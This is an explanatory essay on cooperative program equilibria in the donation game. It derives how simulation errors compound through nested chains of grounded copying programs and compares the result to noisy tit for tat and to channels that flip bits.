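# How errors compound when cooperative programs simulate each other

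## Programs that cooperate by simulating each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other players' programs as input and outputs that player's move. The idea goes back to the 1980s. It interests game theorists because a program that can read its opponent's code can keep a conditional promise ("I will cooperate if you will") in a game played only once. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that program games could model AI agents with open source code, smart contracts, or institutions with transparent rules.

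A program can make its cooperation conditional by simulating the other program and checking the result. If the other program does the same, the simulations form a nested chain, and the move at the top depends on every simulation below it. The published theory assumes that each simulation returns the correct result. Real simulations can make errors, and a longer chain has more places where an error could occur.

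### The donation game and program games

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b > c > 0. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats the repeated version as the most basic model of reciprocity. Take b = 3 and c = 1. A player's own payoffs are then:

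| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting pays 1 more in either column, so two players who can only pick a move both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same choice as taking 1 for yourself or giving 3 to a stranger. (That version adds 1 to every payoff, which changes no decision.)

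In the donation game, if one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is bq − cp, or 3q − p when b = 3 and c = 1. This payoff depends only on the two probabilities, not on whether the players tend to cooperate on the same occasions.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the program version and introduced its standard solution concept. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different one.

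The definition needs a rule for programs that never stop. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, so every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows a rule that assigns a default move, such as defection, to a program that doesn't halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined in such cases and compare only programs that halt against each other.

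### Why exact copies are not enough

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the text of its opponent's program is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it MIRROR, and learned just before printing that Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

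Two copies of this program form an equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and if one player switches to any other program, the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Howard also calculated the scores for an imaginary tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect. Each program plays every other once, and each player scores 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The MIRROR programs finish with 13 points each and the defectors with 9.

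Text comparison can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any payoffs the players can reach through independent (possibly random) choices, provided each player gets at least what they could secure while the others punish them. In the donation game, for example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player gets 0.8 and the second gets 2.4, and the first still accepts this because the alternative is 0.

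But the comparison fails if the programs' texts differ at all, even when the difference doesn't matter. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line produces a second self-recognising program, and that the two versions defect against each other. Oesterheld's example in the AXRP interview is a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The instruction is equivalent, but the text is different, so both programs defect. Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but they probably can't if they write their programs separately. For this reason, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged the copy-checking equilibrium unlikely to arise in practice.

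An obvious repair is to ignore the text and look at behaviour: run the opponent's program against this one, and do whatever it does. This works if only one player does it. The other player, facing a program that will copy whatever they submit, does best by submitting something that cooperates. If both players do it, the first program runs the second, which begins by running the first, which begins by running the second, and no program ever gets as far as a move. Howard described this regress too. (Some later programs avoid it by searching for proofs about the opponent instead of running it.)

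### The grounded copying program

Oesterheld's 2018 paper gave the simulating program a random way out:

```
GROUNDED COPYING PROGRAM
Input: the opponent's program

draw a random number u between 0 and 1
if u < ε:
    return Cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program with this program as its input
    return whatever it returns
```

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot. The program grounds when it takes the first branch and cooperates without simulating anything. It does this with probability ε, called the grounding probability.

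Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Ann's move might come about like this:

| Level | Program running | Random draw | Next step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann's actual program | 0.62 | runs Ben's program | Cooperate (copied) |
| 1 | Ben's program, simulated | 0.35 | runs Ann's program | Cooperate (copied) |
| 2 | Ann's program, simulated inside Ben's | 0.04 | grounds | Cooperate |

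The calls go down the table and the outputs come back up. The third program grounds, so the chain contains two nested simulations and has depth n = 2. Ben's actual move comes from a separate run, which has its own draws and may stop at a different depth.

A chain of these programs can only end when the lowest one grounds, and a program that grounds always cooperates. Each program above it copies the result it receives, so the actual program cooperates whether the chain has depth 0 or depth 200.

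A short calculation gives the same result. Let x be the probability that a grounded copying program cooperates against another one. It cooperates at once with probability ε, and otherwise copies a program that itself cooperates with probability x:

x = ε + (1 − ε)x

Subtracting (1 − ε)x from both sides leaves εx = ε, so x = 1 for any positive ε. At ε = 0 the equation reduces to x = x, which does not determine x. This fits the fact that two plain copying programs never reach a decision.

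Extra spaces no longer matter, because nothing in the program depends on the opponent's text. Moderate differences in behaviour also do limited harm. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says it is unclear how severely a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time, and that the literature has not settled on a formal definition of robustness. With ε = 0.1, the grounded copying program would cooperate with this opponent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, while the copy-checking program would defect every time. Nobody has shown that the grounded copying program's response is ideal.

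### How deep the chain goes

A chain has depth at least n exactly when the first n programs in it all fail to ground. Each fails with probability 1 − ε, so

P(depth ≥ n) = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance that the chain reaches depth n is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any ε above zero. An endless chain would have to pass every depth, so its probability is zero, and the programs halt with probability 1. The chain stops at exactly depth n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε, so its depth follows a geometric distribution.

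The mean of a whole-number quantity like depth is the sum of P(depth ≥ n) over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here that is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

The mean depth is 9 with ε = 0.1 and 99 with ε = 0.01, but individual chains vary a lot. At ε = 0.1, one run in ten involves no simulation, while about one in a hundred goes at least 44 levels deep.

The chain ends even if only one of the two programs grounds. If Ann's program has a positive ε and Ben's has ε = 0, the chain can stop only at Ann's levels, so its mean depth, starting from Ann's program, doubles to 2(1 − ε)/ε.

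*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, gives a quicker explanation of why the process dies out. Each call to the program leads on average to 1 − ε further calls, which is fewer than one. The design is hard to extend because a program that simulated two opponents each time would generate 2(1 − ε) further calls on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half. The calls would then multiply, which Cooper and colleagues compare to a hydra.

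Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, thought even the single chain was wasteful, because at small ε the programs call each other many times for no benefit. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could skip the calls. It would draw a depth from the geometric distribution, take the action of the program that grounds, and apply one copying step per level. Perfect copying leaves the action unchanged, so in that case the compiler could just output "cooperate".

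### Tit for tat inside a single game

Tit for tat is a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld's 2018 paper argues that the grounded copying program does much the same thing within one game. Grounding corresponds to playing the first round, when there is no move to copy, and running the opponent corresponds to looking up its move in the previous round.

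The matching repeated game stops after each round with probability ε, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. A chain of depth n corresponds to n + 1 rounds, played in the reverse order of the calls. The deepest program, which starts last, plays round one, and the actual program plays the final round. In the trace above, simulated Ann cooperates in round one, simulated Ben copies her in round two, and actual Ann copies him in round three. Ben's moves in rounds one and three do not affect these moves, because tit for tat looks back only one move.

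Players of a repeated game collect a payoff every round, whereas only the final move counts in the program game. Multiplying the expected total from the repeated game by ε makes the two comparable. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 per round for 1/ε rounds on average, so their expected total is 2/ε. Multiplying by ε gives 2, which is what two grounded copying programs get. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The corresponding program earns 3ε on average, because its opponent cooperates only when it grounds. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar payoff correspondence for a more general family of programs that share random numbers, including some that react to a longer simulated history.

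Oesterheld's construction also covers other strategies for two-player repeated games that react only to the opponent's last move. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε and otherwise plays the strategy's response to the opponent's simulated action.

### When the pair is an equilibrium

Suppose Ben submits the grounded copying program and Ann may submit anything that halts against it. Whatever Ann writes, it cooperates against Ben's program with some probability p. When Ben's program simulates Ann's, it supplies the same input that Ann's program receives in actual play, namely the text of Ben's program. Ann's program therefore has no way to behave well in simulation and badly in earnest, and the simulated version also cooperates with probability p. Ben's program cooperates with probability

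q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

Putting this into Ann's expected payoff, bq − cp, gives

bε + [(1 − ε)b − c]p.

This is a straight line in p. If the bracket is positive, Ann does best with p = 1, which the grounded copying program achieves. If the bracket is zero, every p pays the same and she still has no reason to switch. So the pair is an equilibrium exactly when

(1 − ε)b ≥ c.

Ann gives up c for each unit of cooperation and gets back (1 − ε)b on average, because Ben's program responds to hers only when it does not ground. She therefore does not lose by cooperating if (1 − ε)b ≥ c, which means ε ≤ 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Oesterheld's 2022 note states the same limit for payoffs that are each 1 higher. The two programs can use different values of ε. Each player's incentive depends on the other's grounding probability, so both probabilities must stay within the limit. At least one must also be positive.

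At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects earns 0.3, one that cooperates half the time earns 1.15, and one that always cooperates earns 2. At ε = 0.8, Ben's program cooperates so often without simulating the other program that always defecting earns 2.4, which is more than always cooperating earns, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

Repeated games have the same threshold. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the total payoffs of reciprocators and defectors when another round follows with probability w. With donation-game payoffs, two reciprocators get (b − c)/(1 − w) each, and a defector facing a reciprocator gets b. Defecting against a reciprocator therefore has no advantage when w ≥ c/b, which is the condition above with w = 1 − ε.

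The result does not guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. The grounded copying program is also not the best reply to every opponent. It gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, while defecting would get 3. Filan thought this rather sad. Oesterheld was less sure, since a strategic author might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting programs that check how their opponent treats unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the cooperator could then do worse against the programs that check.

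### Independent random numbers

The argument so far assumes that separate runs use independent random numbers. Cooper and colleagues make the randomness explicit by treating a program as a deterministic procedure that takes a sequence of random numbers, its random tape, as an extra input. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld writes the grounded copying program this way, using random bits. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates at once if the first three bits on its tape are zero. Ann's and Ben's programs each start with their own tape, and every simulation gets a new one.

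Halting depends on the draws being independent, and so does the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which multiplies their separate probabilities. If each program instead passed its own tape, unchanged, to the program it simulates, every level would read the same first number. If that number were above ε, every level would take the simulation branch and the chain would never end. With a shared tape, the programs would therefore halt with probability ε instead of 1.

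Fresh tapes also justify using the same p for Ann's program in simulation and in actual play. Independence between the two players' actual runs matters less, because donation-game payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. A simulator can also choose a tape deliberately. The programs of Cooper and colleagues pass on the later part of their own tape, so that simulated copies ground after fewer steps.

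## What counts as an error at one level

In the trace of Ann's and Ben's programs, a simulated copy of Ann's program cooperates at level 2, and its output passes up through two levels unchanged. An error could enter at either step. One fault near the bottom can change every output above it, so we need a rule that assigns each fault to exactly one level before we can work out how errors accumulate.

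The error model below and the results calculated from it are original derivations from Oesterheld's definition of the program, not published results. The closest published work is probably the research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a good reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) uses separate rates for errors in perceiving an action and errors in carrying it out.

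### Two error rates

The correct output of a simulated program in a chain is the move its player's submitted program would return, given the same random tape and the same result from the inner simulation, even if that result was wrong. An error occurs at that level if the program above receives the opposite move.

The model needs two rates:

- The false defection rate, α, is the chance that the program above receives "defect" when the right output is "cooperate".
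- The false cooperation rate, β, is the chance that the program above receives "cooperate" when the right output is "defect".

Errors are one-sided if either rate is zero. If the rates are equal, their common value is the symmetric error rate, δ.

Suppose the right output is "cooperate" with probability p. The program above then receives "cooperate" with probability

(1 − α)p + β(1 − p) = β + (1 − α − β)p = β + λp,

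where λ = 1 − α − β is the fidelity. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a program that always cooperates appears to cooperate 90% of the time, and one that always defects appears to cooperate 5% of the time. The real difference between them is 100 percentage points, of which 85 remain, so λ = 0.85.

λ can also be pictured as the probability that a report is a faithful copy of the simulated program's move. Otherwise, the report is a random move, independent of the program, that is "cooperate" with probability β/(α + β). This gives the same error rates. When errors are symmetric, the random move is a coin toss, so δ = 0.05 amounts to replacing one report in ten with a coin toss.

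At λ = 0 the reports carry no information. This happens if α and β are both one half, or if every report is "cooperate" regardless of the facts (α = 0, β = 1). The model assumes that α + β is less than 1, since otherwise a program would do at least as well by reversing every report.

It also assumes that both players' programs have the same α and β at every level, that the draw deciding whether a program grounds never fails, and that errors at different levels are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the same bug could affect every level at once.

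### A chain of noisy copies

Errors make each copy in the chain a noisy one:

```
level 2               level 1               level 0
Ann's (simulated)     Ben's (simulated)     Ann's (actual)

grounds: C  -------->  copies  ---------->  copies  ---> Ann's move
            noisy copy          noisy copy
```

A chain of depth n contains n noisy copies. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the depth-two chain can go four ways:

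| Level 1 receives | Level 0 receives | Probability | Ann's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (correct) | Cooperate (correct) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate (correct) | Defect (error) | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Defect |
| Defect (error) | Defect (correct) | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | Defect |
| Defect (error) | Cooperate (error) | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | Cooperate |

Ann's program cooperates with probability 0.815, including 0.005 from cases where two errors cancel out. If Ann's actual program grounds at once, the chain has depth zero, so there is nothing to copy wrongly.

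### Where the errors come from

The simplest error is to misread the output of a simulation that ran correctly. Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Ben's simulated program might then return "happy to cooperate, as long as the terms stay as they are", which Ann's program has to classify as a move. If the sentence meant "cooperate" and Ann's program classifies it as "defect", the mistake counts towards α. The reputation model has a rate for the reverse mistake, in which an observer perceives a defection as cooperation, and that rate corresponds to β.

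A fault can also occur while the simulated program runs. Suppose Ben's program stores its move as a bit, 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect", and a memory fault flips the bit before the program returns it. If the fault is as likely to flip a 1 as a 0, the errors are symmetric.

Ann's program may also run an inaccurate model of Ben's, such as last week's version, which cooperates where the current version defects. The simulation then runs correctly and gives a clear output, but the prediction is wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only a belief about the opponent, which is a probability distribution over the programs it might be. One design tries to prove that each candidate would cooperate, and cooperates if the candidates that pass have enough total probability. Opponents can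 exploit this design even though every proof is correct, because the real opponent may not be among the candidates that passed.

A program could also predict its opponent's move by reading the opponent's code instead of running it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested twelve language models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best score was 88%, and the models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. Newer models may well do better.

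An accuracy score is not enough to determine α and β, because it counts both kinds of mistake together. If exactly half the strategies had been cooperative, 12% wrong answers would mean α + β = 0.24 and λ = 0.76, regardless of how many mistakes were of each kind. With any other mix of strategies, the score alone would not determine λ.

Misreadings, run faults and inaccurate models can occur at every level where one program simulates another, and a single pair of values, α and β, can cover all three. Suppose a run fault turns cooperation into defection 2% of the time but never turns defection into cooperation, and the program one level up then misreads either move 1% of the time. That program reads cooperation correctly if neither mistake happens or if both do, which has probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704. So α = 0.0296, β = 0.01 and λ = 0.9604. This value of λ is the product of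 the fidelities of the two steps, which are both 0.98.

A slip in the final action can happen only at the outermost level, because only the outermost program acts. For example, Ann's actual program returns "cooperate", but the payment it orders fails and Ben gets nothing. Game theorists call this a trembling hand. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) models it by giving a player who meant to cooperate with probability q a small chance of cooperating with probability 1 − q instead. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses a version in which only cooperation can fail, for example because the player lacks the resources.

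A slip occurs when a player intends to cooperate but fails to. Each player can slip only once, however deep the chain. If intended cooperation fails 2% of the time, the chance of cooperation falls from p to 0.98p, and the slip has no further effect, so α and β exclude slips. In a repeated game, tit for tat copies a slip in the next round. In the program game, the equivalent of that earlier slip is an error in reporting a simulated output.

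### Crashes and time limits

A simulation that crashes returns no move, so the program running it needs a default, usually defection. BudgetBot, a program in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, gives its simulation of the opponent one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished by then.

Suppose a crash happens with probability t, whatever the right output is, and the program above records any crash as "defect". If the right output is "cooperate", a crash makes the record wrong, so α = t. If the right output is "defect", the program above records "defect" with or without a crash, so β = 0.

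Treating crashes as cooperation would give α = 0 and β = t. The fidelity is 1 − t either way, so the default affects the direction of the errors but not how much of a difference in behaviour the simulation preserves. But the cooperative default is easy to exploit. If the rules of the game treat a program that never halts as defecting, Ben could defect by submitting one, while Ann's program would time out and record cooperation.

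A constant α describes timeouts less well than it describes random crashes, because long chains are more likely to exceed a time limit. If every level allows one second, the outermost clock starts first and runs out first, so the actual program defects without waiting for the levels below. A commenter on the forum post suggested giving the outermost program a fixed number of computation steps, some of which it could pass on to its simulations. The deepest simulation would then tend to run out first, and its default move would be copied upwards. In the AXRP interview, Filan recalls a tournament that avoided the issue by disqualifying any program that ran for too long.

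### Random choices and different opponents

Suppose Ben submits a program that cooperates 95% of the time and defects otherwise. About one simulation in twenty will return "defect". This isn't an error, because "defect" is the program's correct output for those random tapes. Running the program again on the same tape would return "defect" again, whereas a chance fault probably wouldn't recur.

Ann's simulation can also differ from Ben's actual move because, as Oesterheld points out in the interview, a simulator without access to the opponent's private random numbers has to supply its own. With Ben's 95% program, the simulated and actual moves differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 even if every simulation is perfect. The simulation is still a fair sample of how Ben's program behaves.

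A single report cannot distinguish deliberate defection from error, but the payoffs differ. Let Ann submit the grounded copying program with ε = 0.1, and compare Ben's 95% program, reported perfectly, with a program that always cooperates but suffers α = 0.05. Ann's program receives "cooperate" 95% of the time in both cases, so it cooperates with probability 0.955, as in the earlier example. With b = 3 and c = 1, the expected payoffs are:

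| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben's program defects 5% of the time** | 1.895 | 1.915 |
| **Ben's program always cooperates, α = 0.05** | 2.045 | 1.865 |

If Ben's program really defects, he keeps what he would have given up by cooperating. But if it cooperates and an error makes it look as though it defected, he gives that up and also loses some of Ann's cooperation.

A real change in the opponent should change the reports. If Ben replaces a cooperative program with one that always defects, and Ann's program starts to receive "defect", the simulation is working. Fidelity measures how much of such a change reaches Ann's program. At λ = 0 none of it does. This resembles what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, where a player can switch to a program that makes any chosen move without changing what the opponent's program receives. They prove that if both players can do this,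 equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the donation game that means mutual defection.

### A correct report that misleads

The definition of an error is hardest to apply when a simulated program defects because of a fault further down. In Ann's depth-two chain, the simulated copy of her own program grounds and cooperates. Ben's simulated program receives "defect" by mistake and copies it. Ann's actual program correctly receives Ben's "defect" and copies it.

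Every program was cooperative, yet the chain ended in defection. Under the definition, the only error happened between levels 2 and 1. Ben's program was right to output "defect" given the result it received, so the report to level 0 was correct. Counting that report as a second error would give this path a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, instead of the 0.095 in the table above.

The report is misleading about the reason for the defection. It suggests that Ben's program treats Ann's badly, when it would have cooperated if the simulations had been reliable. But the report is still a fair sample of how Ben's program behaves, because the actual program runs its own chain of simulations with the same error rates, and faults further down that chain will sometimes make it defect against Ann's too.

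Cooper and colleagues describe a related problem in a three-player game without errors. Player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3, but not both. If player 1's program simulates only player 2's and finds that it defects, player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation one level down. Unlike in that game, nobody in Ann's chain defected first, but her program can't discover this because it receives only the word "defect", which it would also receive from a program that always defects.

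## How cooperation decays with depth

With error rates of 10% and 5%, Ann's depth-two chain ended in cooperation with probability 0.815. Listing every path works for two levels, but a chain of depth 10 has 1,024 paths. A recursion gives the same answer by working one level at a time.

Errors can compound only if simulations nest. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) lets only one player simulate the other and assumes that the simulation is perfectly reliable. Even if that simulation failed 1% of the time, only one report could be wrong, whereas two grounded copying programs can easily produce a chain of 20 reports, any of which could be wrong.

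### The recursion and its solution

Let a(n) be the probability that the actual program cooperates when its chain has depth n. At depth 0 the program grounds, so a(0) = 1. At any greater depth, the program one level down sits on top of a chain of depth n − 1, so it cooperates with probability a(n − 1). The actual program receives "cooperate" either from a correct report of cooperation or from a false report of defection:

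a(n) = (1 − α)a(n − 1) + β(1 − a(n − 1)) = β + λa(n − 1).

This step is valid only if errors at different levels are independent and don't affect where the chain stops. The second condition holds here because the grounding draws never fail.

To solve the recursion, look for a value a\* that another noisy copy would leave unchanged. It satisfies a\* = β + λa\*, and since 1 − λ = α + β,

a\* = β/(α + β).

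Subtracting a\* = β + λa\* from the recursion gives

a(n) − a\* = λ(a(n − 1) − a\*).

Each level therefore multiplies the gap between a(n) and a\* by λ. The gap starts at 1 − a\*, so after n levels

a(n) = a\* + (1 − a\*)λⁿ.

For Ann's chain, a\* = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3 and λ = 0.85, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85² = 0.815, as before.

This formula can also be derived more intuitively. Each report is a faithful copy with probability λ, and otherwise a random move that is "cooperate" with probability a\* = β/(α + β). With probability λⁿ, all n reports are faithful, and the cooperation at the bottom reaches the top. Otherwise, at least one report is a random move. The random move nearest the top replaces whatever was reported below it, and the faithful copies above pass it on, so the actual program cooperates with probability a\*.

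The limit a\* depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, and the speed of the decay depends only on their sum. Error rates of 1% and 0.5% would still bring cooperation down to one third in a very long chain, but it would take about ten times as many levels.

The same formula describes noisy tit for tat, with a(n) as the chance of cooperation in round n + 1. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove a closely related correspondence between simulation and repeated play for the case without errors. In their game, both players watch one nested simulation of their whole interaction before they act, and the simulating device has a small chance of not simulating any deeper.

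### Decay at a 1% error rate

If errors are symmetric, then a\* = ½ and λ = 1 − 2δ, so

a(n) = ½ + ½(1 − 2δ)ⁿ.

If the only errors are false defections, as when a program treats every crash as "defect", then β = 0 and a\* = 0, which leaves

a(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ.

A 1% error rate gives these chances of cooperation:

| Depth | Symmetric errors (δ = 0.01) | False defections only (α = 0.01, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
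| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0.509 | 0.134 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.007 |

The columns barely differ for the first ten levels. Every chain starts with cooperation, so the first error must be a false defection, and β has no effect until there is a defection to misreport. As long as nα is small, a(n) is close to 1 − nα in both columns, so a designer with short chains can mostly ignore β.

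With false defections only, cooperation has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. It halves whenever (1 − α)ⁿ = ½, which for α = 0.01 means every

ln 2 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 69 levels.

For small α the half-life is roughly 0.69/α, so an error rate of 0.1% gives a half-life of about 693 levels. With symmetric errors, cooperation never falls below one half, so it has no half-life, but its excess over one half halves about every 34 levels at δ = 0.01. This is faster than with one kind of error at the same rate, because having two kinds at each level lowers λ from 0.99 to 0.98.

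### Why the two limits differ

A symmetric error flips the move, and a second error flips it back, so the actual program cooperates exactly when the chain contains an even number of errors. At a 1% error rate, a chain of depth 10 usually contains no errors, so the program usually cooperates. A chain of depth 500 typically contains about five errors, and an even count is about as likely as an odd one, so the program cooperates about half the time.

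When false defections are the only errors, no later error can turn a defection back into cooperation. The actual program therefore cooperates only if all n reports are correct, and the chance of that goes to zero as n grows.

For other error rates, the limit a\* is where the two kinds of error balance. At the next level, a false defection is then as likely to turn cooperation into defection as a false cooperation is to do the reverse, so αa\* = β(1 − a\*). If false cooperations are the only errors, a\* = 1 and two grounded copying programs always cooperate, whatever the error rate, because no program in the chain ever defects. False cooperations are harmless only while both players submit cooperative programs, since they also hide real defections.

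Research on repeated games found the symmetric limit long ago. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studies infinitely long games in which players sometimes make the opposite of the move they intended. A single mistake can then lead two tit-for-tat players into "long and costly vendettas", and on average each gets exactly half the payoff of steady cooperation. In the running example, each would average 1 instead of 2, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

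This average is the same for any error rate above zero, because even rare mistakes eventually erase the effect of a cooperative start in an infinite game. A chain of simulations has a finite depth, so some of the cooperation at the bottom can still reach the top.

### Averaging over the depth

Nobody chooses the depth of a particular chain. It is n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the probability p that a grounded copying program cooperates against another one is the average of a(n) with these weights:

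p = Σ (1 − ε)ⁿε [a\* + (1 − a\*)λⁿ], summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights add up to 1, so the constant a\* stays as it is. The rest is a geometric series with ratio (1 − ε)λ, and so

p = a\* + (1 − a\*) × ε/(1 − (1 − ε)λ).

Over a common denominator, the numerator is

a\*[1 − (1 − ε)λ] + (1 − a\*)ε = a\*(1 − λ) + ε − εa\*(1 − λ).

Since a\*(1 − λ) = β, this equals β + ε − εβ, or ε + (1 − ε)β. The self-play cooperation rate is therefore

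p = (ε + (1 − ε)β) / (1 − (1 − ε)λ).

A single equation leads to the same place. The actual program cooperates at once with probability ε. Otherwise it receives a noisy report on a program that is in the same position as itself, and so cooperates with the same probability p:

p = ε + (1 − ε)(β + λp).

Moving the p terms to one side gives p[1 − (1 − ε)λ] = ε + (1 − ε)β, and dividing by the bracket gives the formula above. With no errors, β = 0 and λ = 1, so the formula reduces to ε/ε = 1.

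At a 1% error rate the results are:

| Grounding probability (ε) | Mean depth | p, symmetric errors | p, false defections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.668 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.524 | 0.091 |

Each player's expected payoff is (b − c)p, or 2p in the running example. With symmetric errors and ε = 0.1, the payoff is about 1.85, compared with 2 without errors. With false defections only and ε = 0.001, it is 0.18, not much better than mutual defection. In the theory without errors, a tiny ε only increases running time, but with errors it can eliminate nearly all cooperation. A large ε, however, weakens the opponent's reason to cooperate.

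At each level of the chain, starting with the actual program, the program may ground, and if it doesn't, the report it receives may contain an error. When the errors are false defections, the actual program cooperates if the chain reaches a grounded program before it reaches an error. If ε and α are both 0.01, grounding and error are about equally likely to come first, so p is about one half. Whether a 1% error rate is small or large therefore depends on how it compares with ε.

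The average cooperation rate is also higher than the rate at the mean depth. With ε = 0.01 and false defections only, a chain of exactly the mean depth, 99, ends in cooperation 37% of the time, but the average over all chains, p, is 50%. The average is higher because half of all chains stop before depth 69, and these short chains raise it more than the long ones lower it.

A different stopping rule changes only the weights on each depth. Kovarik and colleagues consider a device with a limited budget, which goes one level deeper with probability 0.8, up to three times, and then always stops. Depths 0 to 3 then have probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. If noisy copying programs followed this schedule, with symmetric errors of 1%, they would cooperate with probability 0.981, compared with 0.963 for ε = 0.2 and no limit. However, a player who sees that the simulations below have used the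 whole budget knows that this is the real game and has no further reason to cooperate, as in the last round of a repeated game of known length.

The formula for p also turns out to have a counterpart in the theory of repeated games. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, consider players who react only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability y after cooperation and z after defection. Over an infinitely long game, two such players cooperate in a fraction z/(1 − y + z) of rounds. A noisy copying program that never grounds has y = 1 − α and z = β, and the fraction is a\*. With grounding,

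y = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − α) and z = ε + (1 − ε)β,

and the fraction is exactly p.

An infinite game can give the answer for a chain that stops because a player with these values of y and z occasionally cooperates regardless of what the other player did. Earlier moves don't affect that choice or the moves that follow from it. The relevant history at any round therefore begins at the last such choice, just as a chain of simulations begins at the program that grounds.

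### Old errors and real defections

Ann's program receives only a move, so it cannot distinguish between a fresh error, an old error carried upward, and a real defection by Ben's program. Most misleading reports come from old errors. In an example with ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and no false cooperations, both players submit the grounded copying program. An error k levels below the latest report reaches Ann's program only if all k programs in between simulated instead of grounding, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The age of the error therefore follows the same geometric distribution as the depth of the chain. On average, the error happened nine levels below the latest report. Checking that report more carefully would catch only fresh errors, which are 10% of the "defect" reports.

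Suppose Ben is drawn at random from 1,000 opponents, of whom 100 submit a program that always defects and 900 submit the grounded copying program. Ann's program receives "defect" from all 100 defectors and from about 83 of the 900 cooperative programs, because each of those produces that report with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.917 ≈ 0.092. So if Ann's program receives "defect" from Ben, the probability that he is a real defector is about 55%.

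If every grounded copying program used ε = 0.01 instead, about 452 of the 900 would produce a "defect" report. With the 100 reports from real defectors, that makes about 552, of which only 18% come from real defectors. Each simulation still has a 1% error rate, but a longer chain has more simulations in which an error can occur and then be copied up to the top. Ann's program would defect in response to all 552 reports.

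### A signal through repeated noisy channels

Engineers meet the same mathematics when a message passes through several unreliable links. Information theorists model the simplest kind of link as a binary symmetric channel, which carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with a fixed probability. According to the survey *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), a row of n such channels acts like a single channel with a larger error probability. If each one flips the bit with probability δ, the whole row flips it with probability

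½(1 − (1 − 2δ)ⁿ).

This is 1 − a(n) for symmetric errors. If "cooperate" enters at the bottom, a flipped bit at the top is a defection.

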